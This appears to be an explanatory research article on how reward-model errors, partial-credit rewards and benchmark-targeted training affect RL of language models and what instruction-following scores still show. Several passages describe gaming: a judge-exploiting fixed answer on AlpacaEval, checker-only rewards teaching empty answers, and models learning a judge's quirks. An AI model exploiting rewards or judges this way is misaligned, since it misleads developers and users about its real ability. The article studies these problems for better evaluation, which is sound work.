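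The theorem bounds the time needed to approach the best reward in terms of *p*, the best response's starting probability. As *p* shrinks, this time grows at least as fast as *p*^(−14/13) with the true reward and no faster than *p*^(−1) with the mistaken one. The difference can be arbitrarily large if *p* is small enough, but the ratio between the two expressions grows slowly and is only about 3 when *p* is one in a million. In the simulation, the best response is more common and there are more bad responses than the theorem allows, so the stall can occur outside the conditions of the proof.

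Shang and colleagues sort errors by their usual effect:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad response |
| A likely but bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: learning can stall on it |
| A response wrongly gets a score below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless |
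| A likely but mediocre response gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids settling on it |

The guarantee for rare responses covers a fixed amount of training. The longer the training lasts, the rarer a response has to be at the start for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out glitches that appear only after heavy optimization.

The helpful error also depends on responses sharing no features. If the best and mediocre responses have opposing features, reinforcing the mediocre one makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If their features are very similar, reinforcing the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely, and scoring the mediocre one low can keep the policy from ever learning the best one. A tiramisu recipe that repeats one word has a lot in common with one that repeats none, so it isn't obvious which case applies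 to real constraints.

### Counting only the errors that may do harm

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify ranking accuracy. For items in which *y*₁ is the best response, their harm-aware accuracy is

$$\text{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_{j\ge2} r(x,y_j)<\max\{r(x,y_1),\,\bar V(x)\}\right]$$

where *V̄*(*x*) is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose that average is 0.5, and a reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will not reinforce a response that scores below average. If the worse response had scored 0.7, both measures would count an error.

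In the example, the better response also scored below average, so training would discourage it too. If it was the best response available, the error would do harm that the measure does not count.

They tested the measure on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, and used ArmoRM as the true reward. The results below come from the published scores. The rank correlation is between each measure and the gain in true reward. The loss is the largest gain from any of the 13 reward models minus the gain from the one that scored highest on the measure.

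| Starting model | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improved the correlations for the two Llama models but barely changed them for the other two. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures were nearly identical, probably because the untrained model's responses scored so low that few others fell below their average. All the correlations were below 0.4, and with 13 reward models, none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

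The reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, but its effect varied widely between policies. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo and the smallest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and it made the other two policies much worse. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won less than 1% of comparisons with its original version, according to a GPT judge. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this decline, since the reward model scored 85.0% for that policy, the same as another reward model whose policy improved normally.

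Accuracy predicted policy performance even less well when Shang and colleagues measured it on items from RewardBench 2 instead of examples from the policy's training set. The two reward models that did worst on the RewardBench 2 items produced the two largest gains for OLMo. This supports testing reward models on prompts like those used in training, though it doesn't show that the responses must come from the policy.

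### Half credit for half the constraints

The same analysis applies to checkers. If a prompt has two constraints, a response that meets only one is mediocre in Shang and colleagues' sense, and giving it half credit might cause training to stall on it.

Suppose GRPO draws 16 responses, of which one meets both constraints, ten meet only the easier one, and five meet neither. With half a point for each constraint, the fully correct response has an advantage of about +2.24 and each half-correct one has +0.45. Together, the ten half-correct responses get twice as much reinforcement as the correct one. If only full compliance earns a reward, the correct response has an advantage of +3.87 and all the others have −0.26.

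To test this, Shang and colleagues added the same pair of IFBench constraints to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with either half credit for meeting one constraint or an all-or-nothing reward. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with half credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met both about equally often, as with a pair that required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word, both rewards tended to work. Small Llama and OLMo models gave similar results with other pairs.

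However, even in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward could teach both constraints, it did so in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither. Success depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses early on. When a model almost never produces them, half credit at least gives it something to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards during training worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

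A large difference in starting rates did not always cause a stall, either. Training with half credit quickly taught both constraints in two other pairs. One of these pairs combined starting with a verb and printing only the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. The all-or-nothing reward worked for only one of the two pairs. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative, so the experiment shows that half credit can hold a model back, but not how often it does.

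Pyatkin and colleagues sum the rewards, which gives partial credit. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experiments, compliance with some rarely met constraints hardly improved, which might also be partly because the policy stalled on the easier ones.

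## What a score shows once training has targeted its criteria

Developers now train models on many of the criteria that instruction-following benchmarks score, which makes a high score weaker evidence of the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. A high score is evidence of that ability only to the extent that having it is the main way to score well. Training on the criteria creates other ways, such as practising IFEval's 25 constraint types one at a time.

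Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss:

$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{not able}\mid\text{high score})}=\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{not able})}\times\frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{not able})}$$

Suppose half of all models can follow constraints in general. If 90% of those models and 10% of the others score above 80% on a test, a model that scores above 80% has a 90% chance of having this ability. If training on the test's constraints lets 60% of the other models score that high too, the chance falls to 60%. A larger test would not help, because the extra high scores come from this training rather than from chance error, which is the problem in regressional Goodhart.

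In an extreme case from 2024, researchers got a high win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by giving every instruction the same unrelated answer, which they had written to exploit the judge. Developers don't normally do this, but the result shows that a score can rise without any of the ability it is supposed to measure.

### How close training comes to the test

How much a score still shows after such training depends on what the training data share with the test. In the worst case, the data contain the test's own items. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air* how Amazon trained an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, largely on public data. For each item in ten benchmarks, they took about 20 eight-word phrases and removed any fine-tuning example that contained at least half of them. This removed 21 examples that matched IFEval items and 130 that matched IFBench items. IFBench's requests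 had not been published before the test came out, so either they have spread since or the matches come from the wording of the constraints. Leaving in so few examples among nine million would probably not have changed the scores much.

Leaks of test items into training data can be much larger. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data for Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2 had a tool for removing test items, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, but had focused on removing them from the data for an earlier stage of training. It has since fixed the error.

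Removing exact copies of test items from training data still leaves items that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the rewrites. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the half that was not rewritten. It did not improve on a related test, TrueDetective, but the model scored close to chance there, so those problems may have been too hard to show a gain. Even when only four in 10,000 training examples were rewrites, about the rate of such duplicates in Olmo 3's real data, accuracy on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. None of the standard filters they tried caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

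Checkable constraints are inherently easy to target in training. Each IFEval constraint type is a template, so a developer can make any number of new prompts that closely resemble the test's. Nvidia did this for Nemotron-4 340B by adding randomly chosen instructions from IFEval's list to synthetic requests. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) also describes versions in which the instruction applied to every later question in the conversation or asked the model to revise its previous answer.

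A later Nvidia report, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), describes reinforcement learning first on IFEval's constraint types and then on IFTrain's. The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage and include results on the judge-scored Arena-Hard.

| Stage | Arena-Hard | IFEval | IFBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 21.2 | 83.0 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 24.5 | 83.1 |
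| Training on constraints | 88.0 | 90.4 | 40.5 | 83.4 |

The model's IFEval score fell by 21 points and then rose by 40, while its MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, hardly changed. Nvidia attributes part of the fall to a reward model that favored qualities that conflict with strict constraints. Reaching 90 on IFEval therefore depends heavily on whether a developer trained for it.

Training and test tasks can also come from the same generator. The software described in *LIFT* generated the tasks for both LIFT-Train and LIFT-Bench, which may be one reason the gains on LIFT-Bench transferred so little.

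In other cases, training and the benchmark share only the judge or the style of rubric. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained copies of an Nvidia model on five datasets from Surge AI, which sells such data. One dataset had single requests with expert rubrics. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the responses during training, but a different judge or a program graded the public benchmarks.

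| Test | Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training dataset | GPT-6.1 Sol | 40.2 | 51.8 |
| ComplexConstraints | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3 | 35.5 |
| AdvancedIF | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| MultiChallenge | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| IFBench | Programs | 72.3 | 76.8 |

The gain was largest on the held-out tasks, which shared a data source and a judge with the training, and smallest on IFBench, where the model also had fewer failures to fix. Training removed a similar share of failures on all three: 19% on the held-out tasks, 20% on MultiChallenge and 16% on IFBench. This is roughly what one would expect if training had improved a general skill, especially since it included no multi-turn conversations and MultiChallenge consists of them.

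Another of the five datasets covered chart reading, and its reward used the same judge and judging prompt as Surge AI's own Chartography benchmark. The model gained 11.2 points on Chartography, 6.5 on ChartMuseum, which another group built, and 1.4 on CharXiv, where the change could be due to chance. The smaller gains partly reflect higher starting scores, since the training removed a larger share of failures on ChartMuseum than on Chartography. However, the Chartography gain vanished when the model lost the tools it had in training for running code and enlarging parts of the chart. It had apparently learned to use those tools on charts, and a benchmark score alone would not show whether it had done this or become better at reading charts.

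### Giving every model the same training

Developers can't keep everything that resembles a test out of training, and they often have good reasons to include it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of the tasks in a test. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They distinguish this from training on the test data, which they consider malpractice.

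They measured the effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the formula

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the compute used to pretrain it, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* is the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

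Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ was no longer distinguishable from zero. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

To check this explanation, they gave the practice data only to older models, which reproduced the newer models' advantage. Giving both groups more practice removed it again. They also varied the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage when the score depended on which answer text a model assigned the highest probability, but a large one when the same questions listed the options as multiple choice. The newer models' advantage therefore came mostly from being better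 at answering multiple-choice questions, not from having memorized particular ones.

Models could all be trained on IFTrain before being compared on IFBench. Li and colleagues came close to a small trial of this when they trained two models on the same constraint data. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 9.4 points on IFEval. After both trained on IFEval prompts, Qwen led by 2.7. On IFBench, Qwen's lead shrank from four points to half a point after both trained on that benchmark's training data. The tests were small enough that chance could explain much of these changes, but they were in the expected direction.

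Testing after equal training, however, measures how well models can follow constraints with practice, whereas someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how well it follows them as released. It also costs more and requires access to each model's weights or a way to fine-tune it. If a checker provided the only reward during this training, some models might learn to write empty answers. Still, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making equal training a standard part of benchmarking, noting that existing benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways even when they are meant to measure similar skills.

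### A possible sign of targeting in reward models

Developers compete on reward-model benchmarks too. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench with scores on a newer test, RewardBench 2. The correlation was 0.97 among 17 of the team's own reward models, but the scores agreed less for other developers' models. This would be expected if some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench, and the team sees it as a possible sign of "metric capture".

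A more innocent explanation is that the two groups of models differ. Malik and colleagues' 17 models include the ones they made bad on purpose, which raises the correlation, and they share much of their training data. The outside models mostly scored high on RewardBench, where small differences can easily change the order. Comparing the two groups over the same range of scores would be a fairer test.

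The history of the training data is more direct evidence. Malik and colleagues describe Skywork's preference data as 80,000 pairs curated to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. A high score on the original RewardBench was therefore partly a goal of the data selection. That doesn't make the resulting models bad, and one of Skywork's later models also led RewardBench 2.

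### Two readings of IFBench's rise

Leading IFBench scores have risen from mostly below 50% in mid-2025 to above 80%. Either models have become better at following constraints they weren't trained on, or developers have targeted IFBench as they earlier targeted IFEval.

IFBench was meant to rule out the second reading, but its test constraints and its training constraints, IFTrain, have at least one item in common and several that are closely similar. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) presents the benchmark as a test of generalization on the grounds that the two lists do not overlap. Even without any overlap, a developer who trains on IFTrain is preparing for the kind of constraint that IFBench uses.

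Chang and colleagues describe their training data in unusual detail. They wrote a pool of constraints by hand and had a language model combine two to six of them per prompt, with a checking program for each. They kept 14,000 of these prompts and added 13,000 conversations in which a model playing the user tried to make the assistant fail, for instance by revising earlier requirements. A response earned a reward only if it met every criterion. The table compares Amazon's model before and after this stage with the official GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer trained from the same base model.

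| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 | 36.0 | n/a |
| Amazon's model before the stage | 90.5 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 45.5 |
| Amazon's model after the stage | 94.5 | 77.8 | 55.8 | 62.9 |

Before any reinforcement learning on instructions, Amazon's model was already 30 points ahead of the official model on IFBench but five points behind on MultiChallenge. A model can therefore have a large lead on IFBench without following instructions better in conversations. Amazon's early lead could have come from the fine-tuning data or from training in reasoning.

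All four scores then rose together, which would be stronger evidence of a general improvement if Amazon's training data hadn't included something similar to each benchmark. The data covered both checkable constraints and long conversations. Nvidia may also have trained with a benchmark in mind. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists "a new multi-challenge dataset" among its instruction-following data, and the name suggests a link to the MultiChallenge benchmark.

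Mehta and Chen's 4.5-point gain on IFBench is the best evidence for real generalization, because the training used rubrics for professional and personal requests, with no checking programs. But the gain is a small part of a rise of more than 30 points, and their model started at 72.3%.

It is harder to tell whether training targeted the benchmark's criteria for the models with the highest scores. Artificial Analysis lists scores, costs and speeds on its IFBench leaderboard, but nothing about training data. Nvidia and Amazon shouldn't get less credit than other developers just because they described their training.

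Both readings are probably partly right. The disclosed training recipes make it unlikely that generalization explains the whole rise, so a score of 80% is weaker evidence of a general skill now than it would have been in mid-2025. Testing the current leaders on new constraints as difficult as IFBench's could show how much weaker. If they kept most of their lead, the generalization reading would be much more plausible.

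### When training on the criteria is the aim

A developer could reply that users want models to follow constraints, so it makes no sense to object to training on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this kind of training to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers didn't ban the practice. Other athletes took it up, and it came to be seen as excellent training.

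A higher score after targeted training still shows a useful gain when passing the test is itself what the user needs. If an app needs valid JSON, a model trained until it almost never produces invalid JSON is better for that app, whether or not the score reflects a deeper ability. This holds only if the checker is accurate and the training covers the cases the app will meet.

It is less convincing when the criteria leave out something users care about, such as the quality of the answer. For the dedicated reasoning models in *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia therefore added a second term to the reward:

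$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the same function as in earlier formulas, and *z* is how many standard deviations the reward model's score is above the average for that group of responses. A compliant response one standard deviation above average gets a reward of 1.73, and one that is one standard deviation below gets 1.27. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its Arena-Hard score fell only from 89.9 to 86.3. It is more reasonable to treat the criteria as the goal when they include quality in this way.

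When a criterion matters only as a sample of a broader ability, a score on it is less informative after training has targeted it. Hardly anyone needs a response in which the length of every word is a prime number. IFBench includes that constraint because following it suggests that a model can handle unfamiliar rules, but this evidence is weaker once the model has practised the constraint. Many of IFEval's constraints, such as word limits and bullet points, are things people ask for anyway. In this respect, an IFEval score may remain more informative than an IFBench score after targeted training, even though IFEval is older and easier.

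### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to test models on new prompts, and both IFBench and RewardBench 2 used unpublished requests. New prompts stop a model from benefiting from memorized answers, but they don't help much if the model has practised the same constraint types. The MuSR experiment shows how much scores on unseen items can rise when training includes rewrites of other items from the same test.

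New constraint types give more protection, but it fades once a benchmark is public, because developers can then train on its constraints or similar ones. Replacing the constraints regularly would help, provided that each new set was about as hard as the last, so that scores from different years stayed comparable.

Keeping a test private protects its items, but developers can still learn from their scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out set among the ways that information about a test can leak into a model. Suppose a developer runs 20 checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 75%, on a private test of 300 prompts. If their results vary independently, the best one will score about 80% by luck. Organizers of private tests should therefore limit how often developers can submit models. Public tests have the same weakness. Chang and colleagues, for example, kept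 the coding checkpoint that scored highest on the same coding benchmark they report.

For instruction following, Mehta and Chen used one judge for the reward and another for the test. This protects against a model that has learned the first judge's quirks, but it works less well for faults that both judges share. If both give long answers higher scores, the model can learn to write longer answers and score higher on the test too. A program or human raters would be a better check on that kind of error.

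The most informative remedy is to report results on tests that the training did not target. In Mehta and Chen's coding experiment, the model gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but lost 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a change within the range of chance. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 6.3 points when it worked through a program used in its training and 1.6 points when it worked through a different one. Reporting only the two larger gains would have made the improvement look broader than it was.

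Untargeted tests can also reveal harm. After Mehta and Chen trained a copy of the model to answer questions about PDF documents, its completion rate rose by 8 percentage points on AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools that it had not used in training. But the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%. AlpacaEval and MultiChallenge could be used to check for harm in a model trained on constraints, as long as its developer hadn't trained for them too. Readers can tell whether a test was untargeted only if developers disclose which constraints, rubrics and judges they used in training.
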